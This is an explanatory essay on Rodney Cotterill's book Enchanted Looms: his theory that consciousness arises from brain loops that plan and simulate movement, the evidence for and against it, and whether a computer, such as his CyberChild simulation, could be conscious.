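# Rodney Cotterill's Enchanted Looms: Conscious Networks in Brains and Computers (1998)

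## What is the book, and what does it teach about the brain?

Rodney Cotterill's *Enchanted Looms: Conscious Networks in Brains and Computers* (1998) is a 508-page book about consciousness. Most of it surveys what neuroscientists knew in the late 1990s about nerve cells, memory, perception and brain anatomy. Cotterill builds on that survey to develop his own theory that consciousness depends on brain loops that plan and simulate muscular movement, and he asks whether a computer could also be conscious. Cambridge University Press published the hardback in November 1998 and the paperback two years later.

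Cotterill (1933–2007) was an English-born physicist who spent most of his career at the Technical University of Denmark. He came to brain research late, after working in physics, materials science and biophysics, according to The Portobello Bookshop's *Rodney Cotterill*, a short author biography that also lists him among the pioneers of computer simulation. For many years he taught a biophysics course in Denmark, which he later turned into a textbook. In *Biophysics*, a review of that textbook, the Harvard biologist Howard Berg remarked that it discussed consciousness and free will, which biophysics books rarely do. By 1998 Cotterill had already edited two volumes on computer models of the brain and written a popular book, *No Ghost in the Machine*.

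The looms in the title come from Charles Sherrington, the British physiologist who won a Nobel Prize in 1932 for work on nerve cells. In *Man on his nature*, Sherrington (1940) described the cortex of a person waking from sleep as a dark sheet that fills with moving lights and becomes "an enchanted loom where millions of flashing shuttles weave a dissolving pattern". Hogan (2018), in *Questions on a Big Idea*, mentions an argument that he took the image from Frederic Myers, who had compared the brain to a factory full of looms in 1887. She also points out that Sherrington was wrong about sleep, since the brain never stops working.

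Cotterill borrowed Sherrington's image of the loom, but he thinks that physiology will be enough to explain the mind. Sherrington thought that the mind went beyond the physiology of the brain, and the Gifford Archives' *Man on His Nature* quotes him calling it "more ghostly than a ghost".

### Aim and plan

Majid Amini's 2001 review of *Enchanted Looms* in the online journal *Metapsychology* gives the fullest account of the book's plan. Amini traces the whole project to a need that Cotterill states on page 172, to judge "whether conscious computers are likely to emerge in the foreseeable future". This is an odd place for a statement of purpose, more than a third of the way through the book and in the middle of a discussion of networks and concepts. But the aim explains why a book about brains spends so long on artificial networks.

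Amini sorts the book's eleven chapters into three parts. The first, "Introduction" and "The ultimate black box", sets out the problem and gives a history of ideas about the mind in terms of its physics. The long middle part covers the anatomy and physiology of the brain and considers throughout how a computational theory might explain them. Its six chapters begin with "Under the lid" and "Games neurons play" and end with "The grand design" and "The first half second", and between these pairs come "Lasting impressions" and "From percept to concept". In the last part, "Midwives of reflection", "The depth of reason" and "The message and the medium", Cotterill tries to explain sensation, thought, emotion, intelligence, introspection and language.

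The psychologist John Mueller, in a review also titled *Enchanted Looms*, says the book surveys brain structures, neurochemistry, memory, imaging techniques, perception, neural networks in computing and the probable evolution of consciousness. Igor Aleksander, a professor of neural systems engineering who reviewed the book for Times Higher Education in 2000, found it written at two levels, as an instructive text and as a progression towards Cotterill's own theory. The theory comes late in the book, as Cotterill describes the unity of conscious experience, one of the features he thinks any theory must explain, on page 320, and the bibliography begins on page 437.

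### Cells first

Cotterill calls his method bottom-up. He starts with what biologists know about single nerve cells and tries to build from it a picture of many cells working together (p. 29). A top-down investigator instead watches how a whole person behaves and infers what sort of mechanism must underlie that behavior. Cotterill grants that a complete explanation needs both approaches (p. 321), but he thinks nobody can properly appreciate the top-down approach before considering what the bottom-up one has to offer.

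An example from a later lecture at the American Museum of Natural History, *Evolution, Cognition, Consciousness, Intelligence and Creativity* (Cotterill, 2003), illustrates the point. The lecture recounts experiments in which Benjamin Libet and colleagues found that a person becomes aware of a tap on the hand only after about 500 milliseconds. (This is probably the half second in the title of chapter 8.) That delay is mildly surprising on its own, but it becomes a puzzle once we know that a signal taking the shortest route needs only about 100 milliseconds to cross the entire length of the brain. We need both the finding about people and the fact about cells to ask what the signals are doing for the rest of the time, so the example supports Cotterill's claim that both strategies are necessary better than it supports his claim about which should come first.

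The bottom-up strategy depends on an assumption of continuity. Cotterill holds, in Amini's summary, that the step from simple nervous systems to the human brain involves no radical change in the physics and no principles unknown to science. On this view, evolution added the cerebral cortex as an embellishment that serves the same ends of survival and reproduction as the older parts. If he is right, a patient reader can hope to build up an understanding of the mind from the cell. But this approach will fall short if a new principle enters at a higher level, however good the cell biology is.

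### The parts of the brain

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals from other cells through fine branches. When the combined signal is strong enough, the neuron sends a brief electrical pulse down a single long fibre. The fibre ends at synapses, which are junctions with other neurons. At most synapses, the pulse releases a chemical that makes the next cell either more likely or less likely to fire. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, and most neuroscientists think these changes are the physical basis of memory.

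The larger anatomy is easiest to learn by following a signal. When someone taps the back of your hand, pulses travel up the spinal cord to the thalamus, near the centre of the brain, which relays signals from nearly all the senses to the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. The signal reaches the sensory cortex on the opposite side of the brain about 40 milliseconds after the tap, according to Cotterill's 2003 lecture. The sensory cortex is made up of the regions that receive such input and pick out its features.

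In Aleksander's summary of the book, the rear parts of the cortex break a sensory signal into significant features, and the premotor areas at the front then recombine these in a form the body can act on. The premotor cortex plans movements. In his 2003 lecture, Cotterill groups it with the neighbouring supplementary motor area as the brain's "muscle-directing region", which he distinguishes from the primary motor cortex, the region that activates the muscles.

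The basal ganglia are clusters of cells deep in the brain that help start and select movements. Cotterill says they control drive, the internal push towards one action or another, and compares them to the clutch of a car. When one of them, the substantia nigra, is faulty, as in Parkinson's disease, the patient starts to move in jerks, like a learner driver. The anterior cingulate lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobes and receives the signals that underlie the feeling of pain. It also controls a part of the thalamus that, as Charles Yingling and James Skinner argued in 1977, acts as a gate for signals passing up to the cortex. Cotterill therefore thinks the anterior cingulate plays a part in attention and, as Aleksander reports, in vetoing planned movements before the muscles carry them out.

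The 2003 lecture also describes roles for other regions. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps anticipate the sensory results of familiar movements. The prefrontal cortex holds possible courses of action in temporary memory while a person compares them, and the hippocampus keeps recent memories that may later go into long-term storage elsewhere in the cortex.

The thalamus's role as a relay and the premotor cortex's role in planning are textbook knowledge. The veto by the anterior cingulate, and the idea that the basal ganglia drive thoughts as they drive movements, are closer to Cotterill's own interpretation.

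### How a network can remember

The book also addresses how a mass of connected cells, at a scale between the single cell and these large regions, can store anything. One answer, which Cotterill discusses at length, is the associative network, a set of simple units that stores patterns in the strengths of its connections and can recall a whole pattern from part of it. The underlying rule comes from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection between two neurons strengthens if one repeatedly helps to fire the other.

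The following example is not from the book. A network has four units, each with the value 1 (active) or −1 (inactive), and every unit is connected to every other but not to itself. To store the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), each connection gets a weight equal to the product of the values of the two units it joins. Units 1 and 2 have the same value, so the weight between them is 1 × 1 = 1. Units 3 and 4 also match, so their weight is (−1) × (−1) = 1. The other four pairs have different values, so their weights are −1. Setting these six weights completes the learning, and the pattern is stored across them rather than in any single place.

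The network now receives a damaged version, (1, −1, −1, −1), in which unit 2 has the wrong value. Each unit multiplies the value of every other unit by the weight of the connection between the two and adds up the results. The unit takes the value 1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative.

| Unit | Value presented | Sum of weighted inputs | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = 1 | 1 |
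| 2 | −1 | (1)(1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = 3 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | (−1)(1) + (−1)(−1) + (1)(−1) = −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | (−1)(1) + (−1)(−1) + (1)(−1) = −1 | −1 |

The new values are (1, 1, −1, −1), the stored pattern. Each sum combines the inputs to a unit from the other three. All three inputs push unit 2 toward 1, because the other units are all correct. Each of the other units keeps its value, because two inputs push toward that value and only the input from unit 2 pushes against it.

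### From percepts to concepts

Cotterill wants networks to do more than repair damaged memories. A percept is what someone perceives on a particular occasion, such as this dog in this light, and a concept is the general idea of a dog. On pages 162–163 he writes that our senses "effortlessly interpret the particular in terms of the general" without our being aware of it, and so convert a percept to a concept. On page 174 he describes the process as detecting the underlying logic in the input patterns and making abstractions. Amini thought this too general to count as an account of concepts.

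Associative networks at least have a property that makes the idea less mysterious. A network of six units can illustrate it (the example is again not Cotterill's). One pattern is the ideal dog, which the network is never shown. Instead, it stores six imperfect dogs, each differing from the ideal in a different single unit, and the weights from all six are added up. For any pair of units, four of the six examples give the same product as the ideal and two give the opposite, so the total is twice the weight that the ideal alone would have produced. The network has in effect stored the ideal dog, and it will settle on that pattern when shown any of the six imperfect ones.

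So a network can do something like generalising without supervision, much as Cotterill says. The generalising is modest, though, because the network arrives at a sort of average over features for which somebody had already supplied the units.

### Where association runs out

From page 167 onwards, between those two passages on concepts, Cotterill acknowledges that association has limits. Amini mentions this but gives no details.

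Some of the limits appear even in a network of four units. A second pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1), can be stored on top of (1, 1, −1, −1) by adding the two sets of weights. The clue used earlier, (1, −1, −1, −1), is now one unit away from each memory. If all the units update together, the result is (1, 1, 1, −1), which matches neither memory. Larger networks can store more patterns, but if the patterns are randomly chosen, recall breaks down once their number passes about 14 per cent of the number of units.

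Another limit concerns time. Amini's review quotes Cotterill's argument (page 333) that an organism must keep a temporary record of enough of a sequence to respond to how events unfold. Otherwise the information in the sequence is lost, and any changes at the synapses will "merely reflect the statistics of the texture". The kind of network described above registers which things occur together. If it treats a melody as a set of notes, it cannot distinguish the tune from the same tune played backwards. This problem is more serious for Cotterill than crowding because a bigger network does not solve it, and because he will base his theory on movement, which depends on getting things in the right order.

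### Real circuits

Amini reports that Cotterill insists on distinguishing brain-inspired computational networks from the brain's actual networks of neurons, and that he thinks anyone who wants to understand consciousness should study the real ones. The four-unit example shows how much the two can differ. Its connections work equally well in both directions, whereas most synapses carry signals one way. A unit in it can push one neighbour up and another down, while a typical neuron in the cortex either excites its targets or inhibits them. Its units all update in step and are all connected to each other, whereas real neurons fire at their own times and each connects to a tiny fraction of the rest.

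A model can leave out these details for some purposes, and the example does explain how a memory can survive damage to the clue. But Cotterill thinks the wiring is essential to consciousness, and that learning by association is not enough, even in a living brain. His 2003 lecture gives the example of the honeybee, whose nervous system contains internal feedback loops that help it learn to associate a signal with a reward. He still classes bees as "unthinking automatons", because their circuit diagram has nothing resembling the attention mechanism he finds in mammals.

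## How does the book say consciousness arises in the brain?

Cotterill writes that "it is the mind that is the product of consciousness" (p. 10), reversing the usual view that consciousness is something a mind has. According to Amini, Cotterill thinks consciousness is hard to define because people fail to separate it from its products. The variety of our experiences hides the mechanism behind them, which Cotterill compares to a little acorn that has grown into tall oaks (p. 332). If he is right, we should look for a fairly simple mechanism in the brain.

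Following the philosopher John Searle, Cotterill names six features that a theory of consciousness must explain (p. 320). Experiences belong to a subject and have felt qualities, or qualia, such as the painfulness of pain. They form a single field that continues from one moment to the next. They are about things, a property philosophers call intentionality. They have a centre, which we attend to, and a periphery, which might include the pressure of a chair. They usually come with a sense of familiarity and with some sense of where and when we are. Movement bears most directly on the first two features, qualia and unity.

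### From muscles to thought

Cotterill begins with what an animal can do, writing that "our goals are all accomplished by muscles" (p. 21). This is obvious for feeding and fleeing, but it also holds for a mathematician, who must speak or write to share a theorem. The idea is old. Amini (2004), in *Behaviourism Is Back!*, quotes Sherrington's remark that "to move things is all mankind can do" and Roger Sperry's 1952 complaint that researchers were too preoccupied with the senses.

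Cotterill next claims that "thought proceeds through the simulation of muscular movements" (p. 338). For example, someone who rehearses a phone call in her head is running the brain's plans for speech while her tongue stays still. This is a covert movement, which the brain plans or imagines but the muscles do not carry out. Cotterill calls his position quasi-behaviorism (p. 344). Like the behaviorists, he explains the mind through behavior, but he considers the internal states they neglected essential.

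Cotterill concludes from these two steps that consciousness depends on the circuits that plan movement. The steps alone don't establish this, because consciousness might arise in the sensory regions and only afterwards guide the regions that plan movement. He needs evidence from anatomy and experiments to rule that out.

### Round the loop

In Cotterill's model, signals pass from the sensory cortex to the premotor cortex. Igor Aleksander, in his Times Higher Education review, notes that other researchers, including Francis Crick and Christof Koch, had models covering roughly this much. Cotterill adds a return path from the premotor areas through regions below the cortex to the rear of the brain, where the returning signals join incoming sensory signals. The anterior cingulate applies its veto, which Cotterill calls the "veto-on-the-fly", along the subcortical part of this path, so the brain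 can prepare an action without committing to it. Aleksander describes consciousness in this model as the loop's sustained readiness to interact with the world.

In his 2003 lecture, Cotterill says the return route carries an efference copy, a copy of a movement command that other parts of the brain can use to predict the resulting sensations. Suppose you are about to reach for a cup of coffee (the example is not Cotterill's). The premotor cortex plans the reach, and the copy prepares the sensory cortex for the feel of a warm cup. If your arm moves, the brain can compare the real sensation with the prediction. If the anterior cingulate stops the movement, the copy can still circulate, and you have only imagined picking up the cup. Cotterill calls the stored link between a sequence of movements and its usual feedback a schema. We run most schemata without noticing. For example, a walker pays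 no attention to the ground until he steps in a hole and the prediction fails.

Libet had also proposed a veto. Shariff and Peterson explain in *Anticipatory consciousness, Libet's veto and a close-enough theory of free will* that Libet thought the brain begins every action unconsciously and consciousness can then stop it. Cotterill instead makes the veto part of the machinery that produces consciousness, so he doesn't need a conscious self that steps in from outside.

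### How the theory changed

Cotterill was still revising the theory when he wrote the book. In 1995 he argued that a site for consciousness should lie close to the highest levels of movement control, where both real sensory feedback and efference copies could reach it, and he thought the anterior cingulate was a likely candidate. David Chalmers's *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness* lists Cotterill's "anterior cingulate system" among a "zoo" of such proposals.

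In *On the neural correlates of consciousness*, Cotterill (1997) proposed that signals flow around a circuit, the "vital triangle", which links the sensory areas of the cortex, a "master module", and the intralaminar nuclei, which are small groups of cells inside the thalamus. The signals travel as changes in the strength of a fast electrical rhythm, much as an AM radio station varies the strength of its carrier wave. *On the mechanism of consciousness* (1997) explains that he included the intralaminar nuclei because researchers had recently found activity there that was related to attention. The master module seems to have the role he later gave to the muscle-directing region, since his 2003 lecture cites the papers of 1995 to 1997 for the idea that all nerve signals converge on that region.

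The book's loop is closer to the triangle than to the single site. This makes the theory more plausible, because one small region no longer has to do everything, but also harder to refute. If a patient stays conscious after damage to one part, Cotterill can say that signals took another route.

Cotterill made a larger change after the book. On page 21 he calls the brain "a stimulus-response device". But in *Did Consciousness Evolve from Self-Paced Probing of the Environment* (2000), he denies that consciousness grew out of reflexes, and in 2003 he reverses the usual roles, treating the animal's own movement as the stimulus and the feedback from its surroundings as the response.

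Cotterill's model for this is the bacterium *E. coli*. It swims forward while its flagellum, a sort of propeller, turns anticlockwise, and tumbles into a new direction when the flagellum turns clockwise. Cotterill wrongly says that it has no senses and changes course when it has absorbed too little food in the last few seconds. *E. coli* has receptors for sugars and amino acids, and Julius Adler showed in 1969 that it will swim towards some chemicals that it can't use as food. Cotterill's point about movement still holds, because the bacterium finds its way by comparing the concentration now with the concentration a moment ago, so it has to keep moving to learn anything.

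### Unity and qualia

Cotterill attributes the unity of experience to a bottleneck in the control of movement. The premotor cortex prevents planned movements from setting the muscles against each other. A muscle can be in only one state at a time, so the system has to follow a single path of movement, and the stream of consciousness follows the same path (p. 374). He had already applied similar reasoning to speech in 1997. The muscles used in speech serve structures that cross the midline of the body, so the two sides can't act independently. He thinks this is why one hemisphere usually handles language.

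The idea is attractive because we take in many things at once but often have to choose one thing to do. However, a person has hundreds of muscles, and a pianist's two hands can do quite different things at once. Imagined movements are an even bigger problem, because an arm's inability to bend and straighten at the same time doesn't obviously prevent a brain from representing both movements at once.

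Cotterill suggests that people can act while thinking about something else because two interwoven tissues in the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, handle acts and thoughts separately when the two diverge. In that case, two streams of movement planning run side by side and only one is conscious, so avoiding conflict between muscles can't determine which one is conscious. A single course of action also doesn't explain why the sight of a cup and the sound of rain belong to one experience.

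Cotterill thinks qualia were a natural product of the "need to monitor the significance for the body" when the environment responds to a deliberate act (p. 357). When you press on a bruise, the resulting sensation is reafference, sensory input caused by your own movement. Cotterill calls the corresponding signals from within the body and brain internal reafference. According to Amini's summary, subjectivity and qualia come from the interaction of the two. By 2001 Cotterill was saying more briefly that a quale arises when attention accompanies a schema.

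This account fits pain rather well, since an animal that explores needs to know at once when exploring has hurt it. It fits less well when a wasp stings someone who is sitting still, and it is hard to say what movement would explain the particular blue we see in the sky.

### The missing half second

Cotterill thinks that Libet's experiments showed the loop in operation. In 1979 Libet and three colleagues reported on patients who were awake during brain surgery. When the researchers electrically stimulated the sensory cortex, the patients felt a tingling in the hand, but only if the stimulation lasted at least 350 milliseconds. The researchers then combined a tap on one hand with stimulation of the cortical area for the other, and asked which the patient had felt first. Cotterill reports that they used such comparisons to put the time needed for awareness of a tap at 500 milliseconds.

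The signal reaches the cortex in the first 40 milliseconds, which leaves about 460. Each crossing takes 100 milliseconds, so there is time for two trips to the front of the brain and back. Cotterill infers that signals are circulating around the loop, activating memories, until they converge on the sequence of movements that fits. He also cites brain scans by Shigeo Kinomura and colleagues, who found activity in parts of the loop when people paid attention to something they saw.

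The arithmetic is consistent with the book's account, but it would be equally consistent with signals that circulated within the sensory cortex, or built up there until they passed a threshold, without involving the premotor cortex. The scans don't distinguish between these possibilities because they used positron emission tomography, which averages activity over tens of seconds and so can't follow a signal for half a second.

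The half second is also less certain than the lecture suggests. Libet's patients tended to report the tap before the tingling even when the cortical stimulation had begun first, so Libet had to suppose that the brain backdates the tap. Susan Pockett reinterpreted his data in 2002 and argued that awareness takes only about 80 milliseconds. She thinks direct stimulation has to last so long because its effects on the cortex take time to build up. *Towards a pluralistic neurobiological understanding of consciousness* reports that even within vision, the timing of the brain activity behind awareness and the regions involved vary with the circumstances. If Pockett is right, the loop has about 40 milliseconds to operate, which is little time for even one circuit.

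A more direct test would be to disrupt the premotor cortex during the supposed delay and ask whether the person still feels the tap.

### Counting letters

In the 2003 lecture, Cotterill describes a test in which the reader counts the letter F while reading a sentence aloud once, without going back. The sentence begins "Finished files are the result of months of scientific study" and ends "combined with the wisdom of years". It contains six Fs, but Cotterill says that most people he has tested find only three, as he did, missing the F in each "of".

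As a sensible control, he uses another sentence, about gnus, that contains six Ns, three of them in the short words "no", "in" and "on". He expects most people to find all or nearly all of them, so the shortness of "of" can't explain why readers miss its F. He points instead to pronunciation, because the F in "of" sounds like a V, and the tongue, lips and jaw make the two sounds differently. He thinks readers looking for an F covertly prepare to say one, and "of" doesn't match. He concludes that consciously attending to a letter has to activate the part of the brain that directs the relevant muscles.

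This goes well beyond the result. A reader could be checking the letters against the remembered sound of an F, which needs hearing and memory but no plan to move the lips. Cotterill also asks people to read aloud, so they are planning speech whether or not attention requires it. And "of" is even more common than "in" or "on", so people may be more likely to read it as a whole.

People who find all six Fs are also a problem for Cotterill. They attend to the F in "of" even though it isn't pronounced with the usual F sound, so attention can't depend on preparing to say that sound. Even those who miss three Fs are presumably conscious of the word "of", since they have just read it aloud. The test probably shows that pronunciation influences which letters we notice, but it doesn't show whether attention is possible without any planning of movement. An experimenter could begin to find out by having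 readers repeat an irrelevant word during the test and checking whether they then notice the Fs that readers usually miss.

### What paralysis and brain damage rule out

People can be fully conscious while completely paralysed. In a classic 1947 demonstration, the anaesthetist Scott Smith had colleagues paralyse him with a curare drug while they kept him breathing artificially. He stayed awake throughout and could afterwards describe what had happened around him. This refutes the view that thinking consists of tiny muscular movements, such as silent twitches of the tongue. It also counts against any movement theory in which qualia need fresh feedback from contracting muscles, as Cotterill's 1997 discussion of internal reafference might seem to suggest. It doesn't contradict his main claim, because curare blocks commands where nerves meet muscles, and the brain can still plan movements.

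The same goes for much of the evidence in *Is Consciousness Embodied?* by the philosopher Jesse Prinz. He describes a woman with fairly normal vision whose eyes have never been able to move, but she can turn her head and presumably plan to look at things. He also mentions amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which cripples movement but spares perception. That disease mainly destroys the neurons that carry commands to the muscles, so it is not a clean test of the premotor cortex either.

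Prinz argues more convincingly against the developmental claim that perception can't become conscious without a history of movement. Supporters, including Cotterill, cite a 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark except for three hours a day. During those hours, one kitten walked around a room and pulled another, which hung in a cradle and saw much the same things. After ten days, the passive kitten didn't blink at approaching objects, guided its paws badly and failed to avoid apparent drops. But it wasn't blind, and it soon recovered. Children born with a muscle-wasting condition, who had never moved around on their own, did as well as healthy children on tests of visual and spatial ability.

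Testing Cotterill's own theory requires people with damaged planning regions. Surgeons sometimes destroy part of the anterior cingulate on both sides of the brain to relieve severe pain or obsessive-compulsive disorder. The patients remain conscious, and many say they still feel the pain but mind it less. This is strong evidence that the destroyed part is not the single site of consciousness. It is weaker evidence against the book's loop, because the surgery leaves most of the loop intact. The change in how much patients mind pain also fits the role Cotterill gives the anterior cingulate.

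In 1983 Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a more revealing case, a woman whose stroke had damaged both the anterior cingulate and the supplementary motor area on the left side. She lay awake but hardly moved or spoke. When she recovered, she said she had been able to follow conversations but had felt no will to reply, and that her mind had been empty. The damage was on one side only, so she may have kept enough of the loop to perceive with. Still, her report suggests that Cotterill's theory fits thought and will, which she lost, much better than perception, a distinction he doesn't make. Recordings from epileptic patients also suggest that these regions play a role in will. *Volition*, part 7 of a series of posts on LessWrong (*making sense of consciousness part 7 volition*), links neurons in both regions to the moment when people feel they decide to move.

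Merker (2007) argues that brainstem mechanisms are integral to the conscious state, and that an adequate account must include more than the cortex and thalamus. All the named corners of the 1997 triangle seem to lie in those two regions.

### Twain and Clemens

Even if Cotterill is right about where the loop is, one could ask why its activity should feel like anything. He answers first that consciousness lets an animal acquire new reflexes during its lifetime. An infant learning to walk, for example, attends to every step, but later walks without doing so. To learn in this way, an animal has to distinguish the sensations it has caused from those that happened to it, because it can control only the former. Cotterill thinks consciousness lets it make that distinction.

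Cotterill says that the raw sensations by which an animal distinguishes self-caused input from other input are consciousness itself. This is his answer to why a brain couldn't label its input as self-caused and learn from the label without feeling anything. He compares the case to a story he found in the philosopher Ned Block's work, in which a biographer of Mark Twain keeps coming across a man named Samuel Clemens, who went everywhere Twain went and did everything Twain did. The biographer eventually realises that they are the same man.

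His wording makes this claim too easy to accept, since hardly anyone doubts that having raw sensations is a way of being conscious. He needs to show that the sensations are identical to the brain's process of labelling, which the story doesn't do.

Cotterill's own examples seem to count against the stronger claim, that labelling and feeling are the same thing. If they were, that would be a respectable answer to why one accompanies the other, just as nobody who knows that Twain was Clemens asks why Clemens always accompanied him. But the biographer's evidence was that the two men never appeared apart, and labelling and feeling do seem to occur apart. Cotterill describes how efference copies correct for the movement of the image on the retina when the eyes and head move together, and he takes this correction to be unconscious. He also accepts Chris Frith's suggestion that people with schizophrenia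 hear their own inner speech as alien voices because the efference copy fails. In that case, they experience the voices vividly even though the labelling has gone wrong.

Cotterill can reply that consciousness needs the whole arrangement, with attention and evaluation as well as labels, and that schizophrenia disturbs only part of it. That is reasonable, but it identifies consciousness with a complicated process that he has only partly specified. Chalmers would add that this identity differs in principle from that of Twain and Clemens. We could work out that Twain was Clemens from enough ordinary facts about where one man was born, lived and wrote, but a complete description of the loop would still leave us wondering whether it felt like anything. Some philosophers answer that a true identity needs no further explanation, however surprising it seems. Even if they are right, we would need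 good reason to believe this particular identity, and the evidence from the half second and the missing Fs is too weak.

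## Does the book show that a computer could be conscious?

The book shows that a computer could be conscious only if we grant two assumptions. The first is that the loop Cotterill describes is enough to produce consciousness, and he has little evidence for this. The second is that a computer running a copy of the loop would also have whatever property of the loop produces consciousness, which philosophers have long disputed in debates about simulation.

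It is also unclear how strong a claim Cotterill made in 1998. According to the publisher's description, he argues that "it will soon be possible to create consciousness in computers". The reviewers don't mention such a forecast. Amini quotes Cotterill as saying he needs to judge whether conscious computers are likely, but neither of Amini's two essays on the book reports a verdict. Mueller praises Cotterill for being honest about what researchers had yet to determine. "Soon" may well be the publisher's word. Cotterill was more cautious in 2003, when he claimed only that consciousness was possible in a simulation he had built, and gave no date. He wrote that he saw "no fundamental reason why consciousness could not ultimately develop" in it.

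### The argument

The case for conscious computers is easy to reconstruct from the theory:

1. Consciousness arises wherever a certain kind of circuit is at work.
2. A computer can reproduce that circuit.
3. So a computer could be conscious.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. But the claim about circuits requires the loop to be sufficient for consciousness, and much of Cotterill's evidence is about whether it is necessary. In his 2003 lecture, Cotterill proposes that consciousness can't arise unless the muscle-directing regions are active. Even if that is true, activity there may not be enough.

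The lecture also discusses Phineas Gage, a railway worker who survived an explosion in 1848 that drove an iron rod through the front of his head. The rod destroyed much of his prefrontal cortex but spared the areas that direct the muscles, and he remained conscious, though his personality changed. This suggests that a conscious machine could lack much of what a human brain contains. It doesn't show that the loop alone would be enough, because Gage still had most of the rest of his brain.

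Cotterill's account of evolution gives better support for the claim that the loop is sufficient for consciousness. He thinks that the parts of the loop existed before consciousness did and served simpler functions, such as predicting the results of routine movements. Then new connections joined them up, and "consciousness had arrived on the scene". If adding connections was all it took, an engineer would need to copy only the wiring. However, these animals were all made of living cells, so the new connections may have produced consciousness only in combination with something that neurons already supplied.

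### Three ways to copy a circuit

The claim that a computer can reproduce the circuit could mean that a program simulates it by calculating what each group of cells would do next. It could also mean that engineers build the circuit in hardware, with components that physically send signals to one another along the paths Cotterill describes. Or it could mean that the copy, in either form, also controls a body and senses the results.

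Cotterill doesn't seem to think consciousness requires special hardware, and when he tried to put his theory into practice, he wrote a computer program. He insists on studying the brain's real networks rather than artificial ones loosely inspired by them, but this concerns which wiring to copy, not what material to use.

The body is harder to do without, and Prinz lists the book among accounts that tie consciousness to embodiment. A system that has never moved has had no feedback from which to form schemata. Once it has formed them, it can run them without moving, as a paralysed person can. The theory therefore seems to require a history of controlling a body, though not constant movement. It does not obviously require the body to be physical. A simulated arm can send a simulated brain the same signals as a real arm would, so if a simulated brain is adequate, a simulated body should be too.

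### Is a simulation enough?

Gamez (2008) points out in *Progress in machine consciousness* that a computer can model the price of gold without containing any gold. Similarly, a computer might simulate fear without feeling it.

Cotterill also discusses John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980 in which someone answers messages in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. We can adapt it to a simulation of Cotterill's loop. A clerk could work through the simulation with pencil and paper, writing a 1 in a box whenever the rules specify pain. It is hard to believe that anything would feel pain as a result.

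Functionalists reply that some simulations are real instances of what they simulate. A simulated pocket calculator really adds, even though a simulated storm doesn't get the computer wet. They think the mind is like the calculator, because a state is pain in virtue of what causes it and what it causes, whatever the system is made of. Cotterill's account of raw sensations fits this reply well, because if having a sensation just is labelling an input as self-caused and evaluating it, then a program that does both has the sensation. But someone who doubts that account will also doubt that feeling is like adding, so the reply can't persuade them.

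Gamez offers two other answers to Searle. The first is to connect the symbols to images and sounds, as the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed. That might give the symbols meaning, but a system could know what "pain" means without feeling any. The second is that brains and computers are both physical systems built from the same kinds of particles, so Searle needs to say which difference between them matters. This seems fair, though anyone who expects a computer to be conscious also needs to say which similarity matters.

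Consciousness may depend on what a machine is made of. Daniel Dennett, in *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*, says that no serious theory depends on building a conscious robot without protein. Researchers stick to metal and silicon because these are cheap and because they are betting that a high-level simulation can capture the crucial functions of intelligence. If they are wrong, they can presumably add some protein. A conscious robot would then still be possible, but a conscious program on an ordinary computer would not.

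The neuroscientist Christof Koch gives a reason to think hardware matters even if a silicon machine could be conscious. He told JPT that, according to integrated information theory, any physical system with causal power over itself is conscious, and he gave neurons and transistors as examples. On this theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts affect one another. A conventional computer simulating Cotterill's loop contains no such physical loop, since the same processor circuits work out the state of one simulated unit after another. A chip with the loop built into its wiring would be a better candidate. Cotterill's evidence can't settle whether Koch or the functionalists are right, because it all comes from brains, where the physical loop and the processing it carries out always occur together.

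Roger Penrose would deny that the program could be conscious, and the chip too if it only carries out computations. He argues that consciousness depends on physical processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Cotterill rules this out by assuming that the brain uses no principles unknown to science. But Aleksander, in his Times Higher Education review, wished that Cotterill had compared his model with Penrose's.

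### A simulated baby

In *CyberChild*, Cotterill (2003) described a computer simulation of a baby, his own attempt to apply the theory. He hoped it would help him find the brain processes that go with consciousness, and perhaps even become conscious itself. CyberChild has only two senses, hearing and touch, and it uses its muscles to make sounds, feed and control its bladder. Cotterill chose these functions because they matter most at the start of life.

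According to Gamez, CyberChild uses up blood glucose as it spends energy, replaces it by drinking milk, and dies if the glucose reaches zero. The milk turns into urine, which fills the bladder. Pain receptors respond to a full bladder, an unchanged diaper and hunger, which occurs only when stomach milk and blood sugar are both low. CyberChild can lift a bottle to its mouth and tense its bladder muscle, but to survive it must also let a human operator know what state it is in.

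The simulated brain follows the layout of a real one at very low resolution. It has areas corresponding to the premotor cortex, the hippocampus, parts of the thalamus and so on, each with 20 "binary composite units". Each unit represents a group of neurons and is either on or off. About half the units in an area are on at any moment, and there are 184,756 ways for exactly ten of the 20 to be on. The model is therefore less crude than its small number of units makes it seem, but it leaves out everything that neurons do within a group. It includes the efference copy connections that Cotterill thinks are vital.

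By 2003 CyberChild had shown no sign of consciousness, and Cotterill stressed that the project was still in its very early stages. In *Machine Consciousness*, a review of the collection that included his paper, the philosopher Catherine Legg wrote that CyberChild didn't seem to have learned any new reflexes either, and she found his conclusion "disappointingly weak". In December 2006 Cotterill told Gamez that he was working on the hippocampus. He died the next year, and Gamez (2008) wrote in his doctoral thesis that the work was unlikely to continue.

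An unfinished model that shows no sign of consciousness is poor evidence against the theory. The bigger problem is that a conscious model would have been hard to recognise.

### Learning and play

Cotterill thinks consciousness is what allows an animal to acquire new reflexes during its lifetime, so he planned to look for this ability in CyberChild. In the lecture he illustrates such a reflex with a sentence about a forest ranger who "did not permit us to enter the state park without a permit". A practised reader stresses the two "permits" differently without thinking. People have to learn to do this, and Cotterill thinks learning it takes conscious attention, as learning to walk does.

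For CyberChild, the equivalent might be a new cry. Suppose it makes the same noise when hungry and when wet, and the operator keeps bringing milk. If it develops a separate noise for a wet diaper, it has learned a reflex that fits the context. Gamez reports that Cotterill intended to watch for such changes in how CyberChild communicated.

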